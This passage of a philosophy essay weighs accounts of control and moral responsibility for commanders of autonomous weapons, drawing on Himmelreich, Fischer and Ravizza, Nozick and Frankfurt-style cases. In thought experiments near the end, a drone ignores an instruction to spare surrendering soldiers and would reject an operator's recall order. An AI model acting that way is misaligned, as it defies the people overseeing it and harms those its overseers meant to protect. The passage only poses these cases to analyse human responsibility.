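Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt Nozick's conditions by requiring a system's behaviour to vary with human moral reasons. In an essay originally titled *Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, Fischer draws an analogy with Nozick's account of knowledge. He holds fixed the process that actually led to an action and asks how it would respond to other reasons, much as Nozick holds fixed the method used to form a belief.

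### Difficulties that carry over

Nozick did not commit to any theory of which situations are close to the actual one, and mostly relied on an intuitive understanding. But whether a person knows something can depend on surroundings they know nothing about. In one case he discusses, Henry is driving through the countryside and sees a real barn. If the area is full of papier-mâché imitations, Henry does not know that it is a barn, because he might have been looking at an imitation. He may well know if the only imitations are in another country.

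The same can happen with control. Suppose a drone bombs a compound as ordered, but only because the operator of a nearby enemy jamming device has fallen asleep. Whether the commander controlled the bombing then depends on whether situations in which the operator is awake count as relevantly similar, much as the weather mattered in the case of the surrendering soldiers.

Barrington describes a more extreme case, in which an officer authorises a nuclear strike that wipes out a country. The officer's friend Frank was there, so the officer concludes that Frank is dead. Nobody knows that a person could have survived by standing on their head, covered in tin foil, with a mouth full of tomato juice, while humming the birthday song. Frank doing this would be a much smaller change than the bomb never falling, which would save the entire population. So if Frank were alive, he would have survived in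 this way, and the officer would still believe he was dead. Nozick's conditions therefore imply that the officer does not know that Frank is dead, which is hard to accept.

The case causes less trouble for control, because we assess control by starting from the order rather than from Frank's survival. Without the order there would have been no bomb, and Frank would have lived. Given the order, he would have died in every similar situation, provided the situation with the tin foil is too remote to count. So the officer could have had control over Frank's death without knowing about it in Nozick's sense.

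Closure also fails for control. Suppose a commander controls whether a drone flies tomorrow. The outcome that the sun rises and the drone flies would occur if the commander ordered the flight and not otherwise, so the commander controls that too. That outcome entails that the sun rises, which the commander does not control. This result seems right for control, although critics treat the same result for knowledge as a reason to reject the account.

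Someone can control a particular outcome without controlling a more general one. A commander may control whether a bridge falls on Monday but not whether it falls by Friday, if another unit was going to destroy it on Wednesday anyway.

Tracking is very close to causation. Barrington compares Nozick's conditions with the philosopher David Lewis's definition of causal dependence. For Lewis, an event E depends causally on an event C if E occurs in the closest situation in which C occurs, and does not occur in the closest situation in which C does not. Nozick's conditions differ mainly in covering a range of close situations, so the connection has to survive small changes in circumstances. If C is an order and E is an outcome, control looks like little more than stable causal dependence. This may be enough for control, but it makes the knowledge condition on responsibility more important, because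 people can reliably cause things they have no reason to expect.

Lewis's definition also needs supplementing when there is a backup cause. Suppose I break a window with a rock, but a bird would have broken it if I hadn't. My throw broke the window, although the breaking did not depend on my throw. In the grandmother case, the family's lie is the backup. Lewis deals with such cases by tracing a chain of dependence from cause to effect. Nozick deals with them by keeping the method fixed, but Barrington argues that this fails when the backup is of the same kind, such as a second person with a rock. In the commander's case, that backup would be a second officer ready to give the same order.

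Another response is to stop relying on what would have happened. In *Actual Control*, Heering (2020) argues that an action responds to a reason if the reason explains it in the right way, even if the two would not go together in other situations. Heering is writing about reasons and actions, but one could say something similar about orders and outcomes. The commander would then be responsible because the order explains the bombing, whatever the second officer would have done.

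## Control as an outcome that follows an order

Himmelreich keeps the counterfactual test and uses it to argue that the drone's commander did control something important. He calls his version robust tracking control. A person has control over whether an outcome occurs if:

1. there is an order the person can give, such that
2. if the person gave this order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
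3. if the person did not give this order, the outcome would not occur in any relevantly similar situation.

"Order" in clause 1 covers more than a spoken command. For a drone, it would probably be a description of the mission in a form the drone can process. The clause requires that the person can give the order, but not that they know what it would do, so it allows some strange cases. A burglar can turn a safe's dial to any combination. The safe would open if he dialled the right one and stay shut otherwise, so he seems to control whether it opens even though he doesn't know the combination. We could say that he cannot dial the right combination in the relevant sense, or that he has control but lacks knowledge.

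Clause 2 is stricter than an ordinary counterfactual. On the usual account, "If the commander gave the order, the drone would hit the target" is true whenever the commander gives the order and the drone hits, because no situation resembles the actual one more closely than itself, so even a lucky hit would pass. Himmelreich also requires the drone to hit in every other situation relevantly like the actual one. Clause 3 adds that an order that makes an attack more likely does not give control over whether it happens if the attack might have happened anyway.

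This definition of control does not require the outcome to match what was ordered. Suppose a commander orders a drone strike on a depot, but a database lists a school's coordinates under the depot's name. Until the error is corrected, the drone will hit the school if and only if the commander gives the order. By this definition, the commander therefore controls the bombing of the school, and ignorance is the only possible excuse.

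Himmelreich offers the definition as a sufficient condition for control, not a necessary one, so someone who fails its clauses might still have control of another kind. A sufficient condition is enough to show that the commander controlled something. But he also says that the commander lacked control over certain outcomes, which does not follow from a sufficient condition. It is best to read this as a concession to those who believe in responsibility gaps. He models his definition on regulative control, the power to bring about or prevent an outcome, and points out that adopting such a demanding standard concedes something to them.

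### Two commands

In Himmelreich's Command 1 case, a commander orders an autonomous weapon to bomb a certain enemy compound at a specific time, and it does. If the weapon is reliable, it would bomb the compound in all relevantly similar situations in which the commander gave the order. Himmelreich assumes that no other officer has authority over the same area, so the weapon would not bomb the compound without the order. The commander therefore controls whether the weapon bombs the compound. This case is a counterexample to the general claim that commanders lack control over what autonomous weapons do.

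In Command 2, the order is to patrol a large region and engage legitimate targets. The weapon is out of contact when it finds a potential target that it must attack immediately or not at all. It correctly classifies the target as legitimate and attacks. Because nothing goes wrong, the case isolates one feature of the original bombing, which is that no human authorised the particular attack. Roff and Moyes, whom Himmelreich cites, think this alone is a loss of control, since a weapon should not move from one attack to another without a human order.

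Here the particular outcome, outcome A, is that the deployed weapon bombs this target. The general one, outcome B, is that the deployed weapon bombs some target or none. Four situations are enough to show how they differ:

| Situation | Does the commander give the order? | What the weapon does | Outcome A? | Outcome B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Bombs this target | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Bombs another target | No | Yes |
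| 3 | Yes | Bombs nothing | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | Stays at base | No | No |

Both outcomes satisfy clause 3, because neither occurs in situation 4. But A fails clause 2, because it does not occur in situations 2 and 3, although the commander gives the order in both. B occurs in every situation that includes the order, so the commander controls B but not A. The same reasoning applies to the surrendering soldiers if A is the bombing of that column.

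A compound that the weapon occasionally missed would also fail clause 2 if those misses counted as relevantly similar. But a miss in Command 1 is a malfunction, whereas in Command 2 the weapon is working as intended when it selects one target and not another.

Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, describes this division of labour as target selection before and during a mission. People who program a weapon to attack all enemy combatants in an area have selected a class of targets in advance, and the weapon then selects individual targets from that class. Miller treats control as a matter of degree that depends on how unpredictable the weapon is, how much damage it can do, how far it can travel and whether civilians are nearby. Himmelreich's definition is all or nothing, but it can allow for degrees if we ask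 how wide a range of results the general outcome covers. A commander who confines a small drone to a line of trenches that civilians left long ago leaves open far fewer results than one who sends a heavily armed drone over a whole region.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

Many people will feel that the commander is responsible for bombing these soldiers, and not merely for an outcome in which the drone bombs someone or no one. Himmelreich replies that this feeling is one of three claims that are jointly inconsistent:

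1. Outcome A was outside the commander's control.
2. People can be responsible only for what they controlled.
3. The commander is responsible for outcome A.

Fischer and Ravizza would reject claim 1. They think responsibility requires only guidance control, which is weaker than Himmelreich's kind of control. The commander seems to have guidance control over A.

Several groups of philosophers reject claim 2. Some accept resultant moral luck, the idea that people can be responsible for how things turn out even when that is beyond their control. On this view, if two drivers are equally careless but only one kills a pedestrian, only that driver is responsible for a death. Others, such as Susan Wolf and Angela Smith, hold that people are responsible for what reflects their judgements and attitudes, so the commander might be responsible for A if it reflected how little the commander cared about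 prisoners. Defenders of tracing hold that the commander could be responsible for A because of an earlier choice that was under the commander's control.

Any of these views would undermine the argument for a responsibility gap. Himmelreich instead rejects claim 3, so he can grant his opponents the other two. Internalists such as Scanlon and Khoury, who think people are responsible only for things like their attitudes and what they will, partly agree with him. But he does not go as far as they do, since outcome B is an event in the world, not a state of the commander's mind.

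He thinks intuition and ordinary speech both favour claim 3. He finds it intuitively clear that others may demand an explanation from the commander, but much less clear what the commander has to explain. It makes sense to ask why the commander took the risk, because taking a risk is what the commander did. People also often say that someone is responsible for taking a risk, which fits control over B very well.

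### Random Killing and Failed Rescue

Himmelreich supports this with a case called Random Killing. A killer has two victims at his mercy and operates a machine that kills exactly one of them at random. Victim 1 dies. The killer had no control over whether victim 1 died, but he controlled whether one of the two died. He is plainly responsible, so a person can be responsible without control over the particular outcome.

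The machine always kills someone, whereas the commander's drone may return without firing. This difference does not seem to matter much. Suppose the machine spared both victims 99 times out of 100. If the killer used it once and victim 1 died, few people would think him less responsible for the death.

Himmelreich adds that it may still be true to say that the killer is responsible for victim 1's death, as long as he is responsible because he controlled the general outcome. This is hard to reconcile with rejecting claim 3. Taken literally, the statement makes the killer responsible for a particular outcome he did not control, so claim 2 is false. If the statement is really about the general outcome, it doesn't explain why victim 1's family has a complaint that victim 2's family lacks. It would be simpler to weaken claim 2, so that responsibility for an outcome requires control over that outcome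 or over a more general one that includes it. The killer would then be responsible for victim 1's death, and the commander could be responsible for the bombing.

However, the killer wants someone to die, while the commander wanted the drone to attack only legitimate targets. Failed Rescue, the case in which a climber and a ranger die on a dangerous rescue, is meant to show that this difference does not excuse the drone's commander. The rescue commander also wanted the opposite of what happened, and still has to explain why the attempt was worth the risk.

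The comparison is inexact. Himmelreich limits his claim to cases where deploying the weapon carries a risk of harm and not deploying it does not. In the mountains, the climber would certainly have died if the rangers had stayed at home, so the order gave the climber a chance of survival and put the rangers' lives at risk. Everyone involved also knew that the rescue was dangerous, while the surrendering soldiers had no say in the drone's mission. These differences give the drone's commander more to explain. War can resemble the rescue in another way, though. If keeping the drone at base would have left a village open to attack, there was a risk either way, and we need to specify whose risk the commander controlled.

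Someone could accept that the commander had control but argue that the commander could not foresee the bombing. Himmelreich admits that this would bring back the conclusion that no one is responsible. He thinks general foresight is enough, though people who make decisions on behalf of others may have to meet a higher standard. Rejecting claim 3 helps him here, because if the commander is responsible only for taking a risk, the commander needs to have foreseen only the risk, and anyone who has seen the weapon's failure rate has foreseen that. Those who accept claim 3 have to explain why general foresight is enough to make the commander responsible for this particular bombing.

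Miller also thinks unpredictability leaves no gap in moral responsibility. Politicians and commanders who knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable are responsible if deploying it leads to unjust harm. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

### One mission and five hundred

How responsibility divides between deployers and designers depends partly on why a weapon fails. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each mission has a 1% chance of ending in a wrongful strike, independently of the others. The chance of at least one wrongful strike in n missions is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Now suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that a single design flaw spoils every mission, and that otherwise they all go well.

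| | Independent errors | One design flaw |
|---|---|---|
| At least one wrongful strike in 1 mission | 1% | 1% |
| At least one in 100 missions | 63.4% | 1% |
| At least one in 500 missions | 99.3% | 1% |
| Expected number in 500 missions | 5 | 5 |

A commander who orders a single mission takes the same 1% risk in both cases. But if errors are independent, a general who orders 500 missions can be almost certain that at least one will result in a wrongful strike. This outcome fails to satisfy clause 2 only because there is a 0.7% chance that every mission goes well. Unlike outcome B, it does not include the possibility that nothing bad happens. So the general comes close to controlling a definite wrong, although none of the officers who order the individual missions does.

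Because the design flaw would spoil every mission, ordering more missions makes the disaster much larger if the flaw exists, but does not make a wrongful strike any more likely. Whether the flaw exists depends on the designers. One realistic test would have revealed it, so designers who skipped that test would have little excuse. A flaw that appeared only when soldiers tried to surrender would be easier to miss.

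Himmelreich discusses only the commander, but his definition of control fits designers too. If the armed forces will fly the drone regardless, whether the wrongful strikes occur depends on whether the designers fix the flaw before releasing it. If the drone already has the flaw, it depends on whether the general orders the missions. Each has control as long as we hold the other's decision fixed. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp place indirect blame on those who build or regulate a machine. This suits the design flaw, but not independent errors that a general knew about and accepted.

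After the first wrongful strike, the deployer has reason to think the next mission is riskier. If the errors are independent, the risk is still 1%, but if there is a design flaw, the next mission is certain to go wrong. Suppose the strike happens on the first mission, and the commander had thought the two explanations equally likely. They made the strike equally probable, so they remain equally likely, and the commander should now put the risk on the second mission at 50.5%. Sending the drone out again without an investigation would be reckless, even if the first order had been reasonable.

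### Is this only control over deployment?

Outcome B includes a patrol on which the weapon bombs nothing. In the table of four situations, B occurs in exactly those where the weapon goes on its mission. Himmelreich represents outcomes as sets of possible situations, so two descriptions that fit the same set describe the same outcome. "The weapon is deployed and bombs some target or none" therefore describes the same outcome as "the weapon is deployed". Sparrow and Matthias never denied that someone controls whether the weapon is deployed.

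Himmelreich does not describe B consistently. At one point, he says that the weapon is deployed and bombs some target, but this fails clause 2 because the weapon bombs nothing in situation 3. Elsewhere he says that the commander controls whether the weapon might bomb some targets, and that this is control over a risk of harm. This is his best reply, because the order creates a chance that the weapon will bomb someone where there would otherwise be none.

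A risk is more than a deployment. A commander might be able to send an unarmed drone with a camera, an armed drone over an empty valley, or the same armed drone over a town. Each order deploys a drone, but the chances of killing someone differ enormously, and the commander controls which of these risks people face. Himmelreich notes that risks are standard outcomes in decision theory, where a choice can be between gambles as well as between certain results.

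*The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) gives an example that supports this reading. A person presses a button to start a fully automated car factory. In one version, the robots build the car as designed, and Calderonio thinks it reasonable to hold the person responsible for the result. In another, a part is missing, and the robots alter the design to work around it. Calderonio thinks it may be too much to hold the person entirely responsible for the altered car, because they could neither foresee nor control the change. The risk of pressing the button, and what the person knows about that risk, can explain why the verdicts differ, but control over starting the factory cannot, because it is the same in both versions. A person who knew that the robots sometimes improvise would have much less excuse.

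### How unlikely may a harm be?

Himmelreich's definition sets no limit on how improbable a particular outcome can be and still belong to the general one. He asks what the limit should be but leaves the question open. Suppose a host invites a friend to dinner, and the friend dies in a car crash on the way. The friend would not have made the journey without the invitation, so the host controlled the general outcome that the friend set out and either arrived or did not. But hardly anyone would hold the host responsible for the death.

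We could exclude very improbable events by saying that the situations in which they happen are not relevantly similar. But any cut-off gives odd results when people repeat an action. Suppose we ignore risks below 1 in 1,000, and each mission has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a wrongful strike. No commander would then have control over any such risk. Yet 10,000 missions would lead to five wrongful strikes on average, and if the missions are independent, the chance of at least one would be 99.3%.

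It is better to count the harm as part of the general outcome, however improbable it is, and use the other conditions on responsibility to decide who is responsible for it. The host could easily justify the invitation, because the risk was ordinary and the friend chose to come. A commander who exposed prisoners to the same probability of harm would find that harder to justify. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's idea of a morally acceptable risk is a suitable standard here, although they use it to judge machines and the people who build them.

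This reply makes control very common, since almost anyone who starts anything controls a general outcome that includes something terrible. So Himmelreich's argument removes one obstacle to holding the commander responsible, but responsibility must then depend mostly on what the commander knew and whether the risk was justified. He seems to accept this, as he says that control is at most part of what makes someone responsible.

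### Responsibility for the deaths themselves

Oimann and Tollon criticize Himmelreich's argument directly in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*. They place him among philosophers who think that being responsible comes first and determines whom others may hold responsible. Tigard and Coeckelbergh, who also deny that there is a gap, start instead from people's practices of holding each other responsible. Oimann and Tollon argue that neither group's solution fully succeeds, because the two groups disagree about what the problem is. This describes the debate fairly, but it does not identify a mistaken step in the argument about control.

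Himmelreich compares the drone to a subordinate soldier and quotes a US Army regulation that makes commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. Someone who starts from practices might therefore think that armies have already answered the question. Miller, however, separates moral responsibility from the institutional responsibility that comes with a role, and the regulation might establish only the latter. The comparison is also limited, because a human soldier who commits a crime may have to answer for it along with the commander, but when the drone bombs prisoners, there may be only the commander's responsibility for taking the risk.

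Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, makes a related objection to others who deny the gap. Oimann argues that those who believe in the gap claim only that the individuals who use a weapon cannot be responsible for the harm it goes on to cause, and that pointing to designers, or to people who merely risked some harm, does not answer this claim. Himmelreich avoids the objection about designers, since a commander is a user, but the objection about risk applies to him because he rejects claim 3 and so makes the commander responsible for the risk and not for the bombing.

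Himmelreich's own three conditions for a responsibility gap make the difficulty worse. The drone, a minimal agent, bombed these soldiers. On his view, the commander is not responsible for the bombing, and he names no one else who is. A pilot who picked out and bombed the same column would normally be responsible. So all three conditions seem to hold, and there is a gap for the bombing even if there is none for the risk.

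Himmelreich could reply that the pilot is in the same position as the commander. A bomb can miss and a release mechanism can jam, so the pilot does not determine the particular outcome in all relevantly similar situations either. If the pilot is also responsible only for taking a risk, the last condition fails and the gap disappears. But then people would hardly ever be responsible for a particular death, which is far from how we normally think about killing.

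Wood (2024) goes to the other extreme and says that in almost all cases some human is responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it. Taken literally, this includes consequences no one could have foreseen. The weaker version of claim 2 avoids both extremes. The commander controlled a general outcome that included these deaths, and so can be responsible for them if the commander also meets the other conditions for responsibility. Defenders of the gap would insist that responsibility for a death requires control over that particular death, but then the killer who let a machine choose between two victims would be responsible for neither death.

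## Guidance control and responsibility for consequences

On Himmelreich's definition, a commander who orders the bombing of a compound does not control whether it is bombed if another unit would have bombed it anyway. Yet we rarely excuse a killer because someone else was ready to do the killing. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed an account of responsibility on which such a killer can still be responsible. They ask how an outcome actually came about, and use counterfactual conditionals mainly to describe the process that led to it.

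### Two kinds of control

Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, imagines two drivers who turn right in exactly the same way. The first has a car that works properly and could have turned left. The second has a car with a hidden steering fault that would have sent it right, along the same path, even if the driver had tried to go left. The second driver never tries, so the fault doesn't affect the drive. Both drivers guide their cars, which Fischer calls guidance control. Only the first driver also has regulative control, the power to make the car go somewhere else.

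The driver of the faulty car could still have tried to turn left. Fischer accepts this in *Precis of My Way* (2010) and turns to a type of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced, in which even the attempt is impossible. In the version in Fischer's *Responsibility and Control* (1982), a surgeon called Black secretly puts a device in Jones's brain and connects it to a computer. If Jones showed any inclination to vote for Carter, the computer would make him choose and vote for Reagan. But Jones votes for Reagan for his own reasons, and the computer does nothing. He seems responsible for his vote, although he could not have voted otherwise.

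One reply is that Jones did have an alternative, because he could have shown an inclination to vote for Carter. Fischer calls this a mere flicker of freedom. If Jones had shown that inclination, the computer would have overridden his reasoning, and it is hard to see how the possibility of losing control could make him responsible. Fischer concludes that responsibility requires guidance control but not regulative control.

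### Responding to reasons

An agent has guidance control of an action if the action comes from the agent's own mechanism and that mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons. Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean only the way the action comes about, such as ordinary deliberation or electrical stimulation of the brain. We keep the mechanism fixed when we test how it responds. Jones deliberated in the ordinary way, so we ask what he would have done if he had deliberated that way but had different reasons. We leave the computer out of this test because it played no part in his deliberation.

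A mechanism can respond to reasons to different degrees:

- **Strongly responsive:** if there were sufficient reason to act differently and the mechanism operated, the agent would recognise that reason and act on it.
- **Weakly responsive:** there is at least one possible situation, with the same laws of nature, in which the mechanism operates and the agent acts differently because of a reason to do so.
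- **Moderately responsive:** the agent would recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, including some moral reasons, and would act on one of them in at least one possible situation.

Fischer compares strong responsiveness with Nozick's idea of an action that tracks value. Requiring strong responsiveness for responsibility would be too strict, because it would excuse weak-willed people and others who knowingly do wrong. Requiring only weak responsiveness would be too lenient, since someone could meet that standard by responding to one bizarre incentive and no others.

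Moderate responsiveness may still require too little. The philosopher Alfred Mele describes Fred, who is so afraid of leaving his house that he has stayed inside for ten years and misses his daughter's wedding. He would have left if the house had been on fire, so he apparently counts as moderately responsive. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that Fred is responsible for staying at home but would not be inclined to blame him. They want to distinguish him from someone with a truly irresistible urge or someone whose brain another person controls. This is reasonable, but it means that showing a commander had guidance control is only a small part of showing that the commander is to blame.

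### Making a mechanism one's own

Someone could implant a mechanism that responds to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza describe Judith, who has always been peaceful. Scientists secretly give her a strong desire to be violent, and she attacks a friend. She would have restrained herself if that had been the only way to save the earth from nuclear annihilation, so she still responds to some reasons. Michael Bratman thinks she is culpable because she could have resisted the desire. Fischer and Ravizza think this is too harsh and that she is not responsible, because the mechanism is not yet hers.

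On their view, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for acting from it. Clarke (2011) explains in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry* that this largely means accepting that others may properly hold them responsible for the actions the mechanism produces. Judith could do this later, for example after finding out about the operation.

Fischer and Ravizza make responsibility depend partly on what agents believe about themselves. Mele imagines Phil, who has concluded after long reflection that moral responsibility is a useful myth. Fischer and Ravizza hold that Phil is therefore not an appropriate target for resentment or gratitude. But it seems wrong that a commander could escape responsibility for a bombing by sincerely adopting a philosophical theory. Fischer later said that he could, if necessary, drop the requirement about agents' beliefs and keep his main claims.

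### From the movement to the event

The captain of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez was presumably responsible for how he steered the ship. Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Responsibility for Consequences*, point out that people care much more about the oil slick that followed. To cover such cases, they divide the path to a consequence into two stages, from the mechanism to the bodily movement and from that movement to the event in the world.

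*The Inevitable* (Fischer and Ravizza 1992) also distinguishes two ways of thinking about a consequence. A consequence-particular is tied to its actual causes, so different causes would have produced a different consequence-particular. A consequence-universal is a state of affairs that different causes could have brought about. If a gunman shoots a mayor, the mayor's being shot in that way is a consequence-particular, and the fact that the mayor is shot is a consequence-universal. A consequence-universal can still be a specific outcome. For example, that the drone bombs this column is a consequence-universal because several different chains of events could lead to it.

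Fischer and Ravizza's test is mainly for consequence-universals. Suppose a person performs action X through a mechanism of type M, and X causes consequence C through a process of type P. The whole sequence is responsive if and only if there is some other action Y such that:

1. In some possible situation, a mechanism of type M operates, the person has a reason to do Y, and the person does Y.
2. If the person did Y, a process of type P took place, and no triggering event occurred except those that actually occurred, C would not occur.

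A triggering event is one that would start a chain of causes leading to C, as lightning might start the fire that destroys a house. Clause 2 therefore leaves out any backup cause that never occurred, whether another person's action or a natural event, but keeps everything that did happen, including what other people did. This is what Fischer and Ravizza mean when they say the second stage must be sensitive to action.

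The person must also satisfy the knowledge conditions, and must not have brought C about solely because they believed they could not prevent it. The 1992 version requires only weak responsiveness in the first stage. Fischer later required moderate responsiveness and replaced "action" with "bodily movement", but kept the structure.

### Assassin and Missile

In the case called Assassin, Sam tells his friend Jack that he plans to murder the mayor. Jack likes the plan but worries that Sam might waver, so he secretly puts a device in Sam's brain that he will use to make Sam carry out the murder if Sam wavers. Sam never wavers, and shoots the mayor for his own reasons. Sam could not have prevented the mayor from being shot, but he seems responsible for it.

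Sam is also responsible under the test. He acted on ordinary deliberation, which could have responded to a reason not to shoot. If he had not pulled the trigger, and Jack had done nothing, the mayor would have lived. Clause 2 matters more if Jack has no device but waits in the crowd with a rifle, ready to shoot if Sam does not. Jack's shot is a triggering event that never occurred, so the test excludes it, and Sam is still responsible.

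In Missile, Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington. Joan cannot keep it out of the city, but she has a weapon that can deflect it to a less populated part, and she uses it. She may well be responsible for the fact that the missile hits one district and not another, but she does not seem responsible for the fact that it hits Washington. Elizabeth's launch is also a triggering event, but the test keeps it because it actually happened, and given the launch, the missile hits Washington whatever Joan does.

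Neither Sam nor Joan could have prevented the outcome, but a missile already on its way made it inevitable for Joan, while a device that did nothing made it inevitable for Sam.

Peter van Inwagen denies that this difference matters. He holds that people are responsible for an event only if they could have prevented it, and applies the same rule to states of affairs. His rule gives the expected verdict on Joan. He would say that Sam is responsible for this particular killing, because a killing caused by Jack's device would have been a different event, but not for the fact that the mayor was shot, since the mayor would have been shot anyway.

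Fischer questions whether which event occurs depends so closely on its causes. If the Emperor of Japan had ordered the attack on Pearl Harbor in different words, it would seem odd to call the result a different attack. Fischer also argues that control requires more than the possibility of a different event. The agent must be able to bring that event about through their own reasoning, which someone controlled by a device cannot do.

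The dispute also bears on responsibility for actions. Michon (2018) argues in *La responsabilité pour ce qui est inévitable* that Frankfurt's strategy applies to consequences as well as to actions. If the strategy failed for consequences, this would weaken but not defeat the case that people can be responsible for actions they could not have avoided. Sam would still have to answer for the killing as it happened, so van Inwagen's view is less strange than it sounds. But it is unclear who would then be responsible for the fact that the mayor was shot. Jack is a poor candidate, since his device did nothing.

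### Why there is no simple rule for "or"

Van Inwagen also argues for his verdict on Sam. If Sam were responsible for the fact that he shot the mayor either on his own or because of the device, he should also be responsible for the fact that either he shot the mayor or 2 + 2 = 4, and nobody is responsible for that.

Robert Heinaman tried to answer this argument with two principles about statements that contain "or":

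- **Principle I:** if someone is responsible for A, they are also responsible for "A or F", where F is any false statement other than "not A".
- **Principle II:** if A is true and someone is not responsible for it, they are not responsible for "A or P" either, whatever P is.

Principle I extends Sam's responsibility to the statement that he shot on his own or because of the device, since the device did not make him shoot. It does not extend his responsibility to the statement that he shot on his own or 2 + 2 = 4, since 2 + 2 = 4 is true. Principle II explains why he is not responsible for that second statement.

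Missile refutes Principle I. Suppose Washington had only three districts, and Joan sent the missile to the northern one. She is responsible for its hitting the north, and it did not hit the south or the east. Applied twice, Principle I implies that she is responsible for its hitting the north, the south or the east. But that is the same as its hitting Washington, for which she is not responsible.

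Fischer and Ravizza also use Missile against Heinaman's wider account, on which people are responsible for whatever their knowing and intentional actions help to explain. They argue that Joan's action helps explain why the missile hits Washington as much as Sam's helps explain the mayor's death. Heinaman could reply that only Elizabeth's launch explains why the missile hits Washington, so this objection is weaker than the one to Principle I.

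Assassin refutes Principle II. Sam is not responsible for the fact (A) that Jack has an infallible device in Sam's brain and will use it if Sam wavers. But A guarantees that the mayor is shot, so "A or the mayor is shot" is true in exactly the same situations as "the mayor is shot". Principle II therefore implies that Sam is not responsible for the fact that the mayor is shot, although he plainly seems to be.

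Van Inwagen could accept that result. It is harder to accept in another case, Joint Assassins, in which Charlie and Betty shoot the president at the same moment without knowing about each other. Either bullet alone would have been fatal. Charlie is not responsible for Betty's shot, and her shot guarantees that the president dies, so Principle II implies that Charlie is not responsible for the death. The same reasoning applies to Betty, which means that neither of them is responsible for it.

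Each combined statement needs its own test, so no simple rule works. If Sam had not fired and the device had stayed unused, it would be false that he shot the mayor on his own or because of the device, but 2 + 2 would still be 4. Fischer and Ravizza therefore propose a more careful principle. If someone is responsible for one state of affairs because of a responsive sequence, and that state is enough for a second, they are also responsible for the second, provided that the second is also responsive relative to that sequence. Closure fails for Nozick's account of knowledge for a similar reason.

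### Joan and the commander

Joan settles a particular outcome, which district the missile hits, but not the general outcome that it hits the city. The drone's commander, by giving the order, settles the general outcome that the drone goes out and bombs some target or none, but not the particular outcome that it bombs this column. The table compares what Himmelreich's robust tracking control and guidance control imply, assuming that Sam's gun and Joan's weapon work reliably.

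| Outcome | Would it have happened if the person had acted otherwise? | Was it bound to happen once the person acted? | Robust tracking control? | Guidance control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam: the mayor is shot | Yes, because of Jack's device | Yes | No | Yes |
| Joan: the missile hits this district | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Joan: the missile hits the city | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Commander: the drone bombs this column | No | No | No | Yes |
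| Commander: the deployed drone bombs some target or none | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The accounts disagree about the column because Fischer and Ravizza do not require that the outcome be bound to follow the action. The commander could have kept the drone at base for a good reason, such as a report that the enemy was about to surrender, and the drone would then not have bombed these soldiers. This is enough for guidance control, so the commander can be responsible for the bombing itself, and this responsibility need not derive from responsibility for a general outcome.

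This makes guidance control very easy to have. Even the dinner host has it over the friend's death, so here too most excuses must rest on the other conditions on responsibility.

### When the machine decides

Fischer and Ravizza's test treats the captain and the commander alike, even though a drone selected the target after the commander's order, while no decision came between the captain's steering and the oil slick. The test does not remove the drone's decision, because that decision really happened. The result depends only on whether the bombing would have followed if the commander had acted otherwise.

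This is plausible for a drone but less so for a person, as Sparrow's comparison with parents shows. If an adult son commits a murder, his parents satisfy clause 2, because it would not have happened if they had never had a child. We could excuse them because they could not have foreseen it, but many people would also say that the murder was the son's own decision and that he is the one who must answer for it. The test does not account for this second excuse. The excuse would not help the commander much anyway, because the drone cannot answer for its decision. Even if its program responded to moral reasons, the drone does not accept that others may hold it responsible, so on Fischer and Ravizza's account it does not own its mechanism.

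The test also requires only one alternative action that would have avoided the result. Suppose the commander tells the drone to spare anyone who surrenders, but the drone ignores this and would have bombed the column whatever the instruction. The commander still has guidance control over the bombing, because the commander could have kept the drone at base. Fischer and Ravizza do not require the second stage to respond to the commander's reasons, a requirement that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven later placed on the system itself.

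Machines that would have acted but did not are harder to deal with. Clarke uses several cases about omissions to show why. In Sharks, John sees a child drowning and decides not to help. He does not know that sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. Clarke agrees with Fischer and Ravizza that John may be responsible for not trying to save the child, but not for failing to save the child. Swenson draws on the same case in *Moral Luck and Avoidability*, and has used it to defend the requirement that people have alternatives.

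Like Jack's rifle shot, which the test leaves out, the sharks' attack never happened. If the test left out the attack too, John would be responsible. Fischer and Ravizza keep it in because, they say, John's jump would itself have set off the sharks' reaction, so that reaction would not have started a new chain of causes. But they also discuss a case in which the sharks are in a pen and a man would have released them if John had jumped in. They treat opening the gate as a triggering event, leave it out, and hold John responsible, even though the man would also have been reacting to John's jump.

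Clarke thinks they are wrong about the penned sharks. He says John would not be responsible if a shark excited by the splash would have rammed the gate open, and that it should make no difference if a man would have opened it instead. Similarly, he says that if a door would have locked when the person inside tried to leave, our verdict should not depend on whether a man or a machine would have locked it.

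Suppose an operator watches the drone approach the surrendering soldiers and does not bother to recall it. Unknown to the operator, the drone would have assessed the recall order and rejected it. If that decision counts as a triggering event, the test leaves it out, and the operator is responsible for failing to stop the bombing. If it is more like the sharks' reaction, the operator is not responsible. Fischer and Ravizza admit that the idea of a triggering event is fuzzy but say it is clear enough for their cases, though it does not seem clear enough for this one.

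Clarke proposes a requirement that avoids the problem. Roughly, people are responsible for not doing something only if they could have done it had they intended to, or if they are responsible for the fact that they couldn't have. On this view, the operator is not responsible for failing to stop the bombing, whether the drone would have decided to reject the order or would have failed to receive it because of a broken receiver. The operator could still be responsible for not trying. An operator who had earlier disabled the recall function could also be responsible for failing to stop the bombing. This seems the better answer for omissions, but it leaves open what to say about people who do something that a machine would have done if they hadn't.

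### Consequences with several causes

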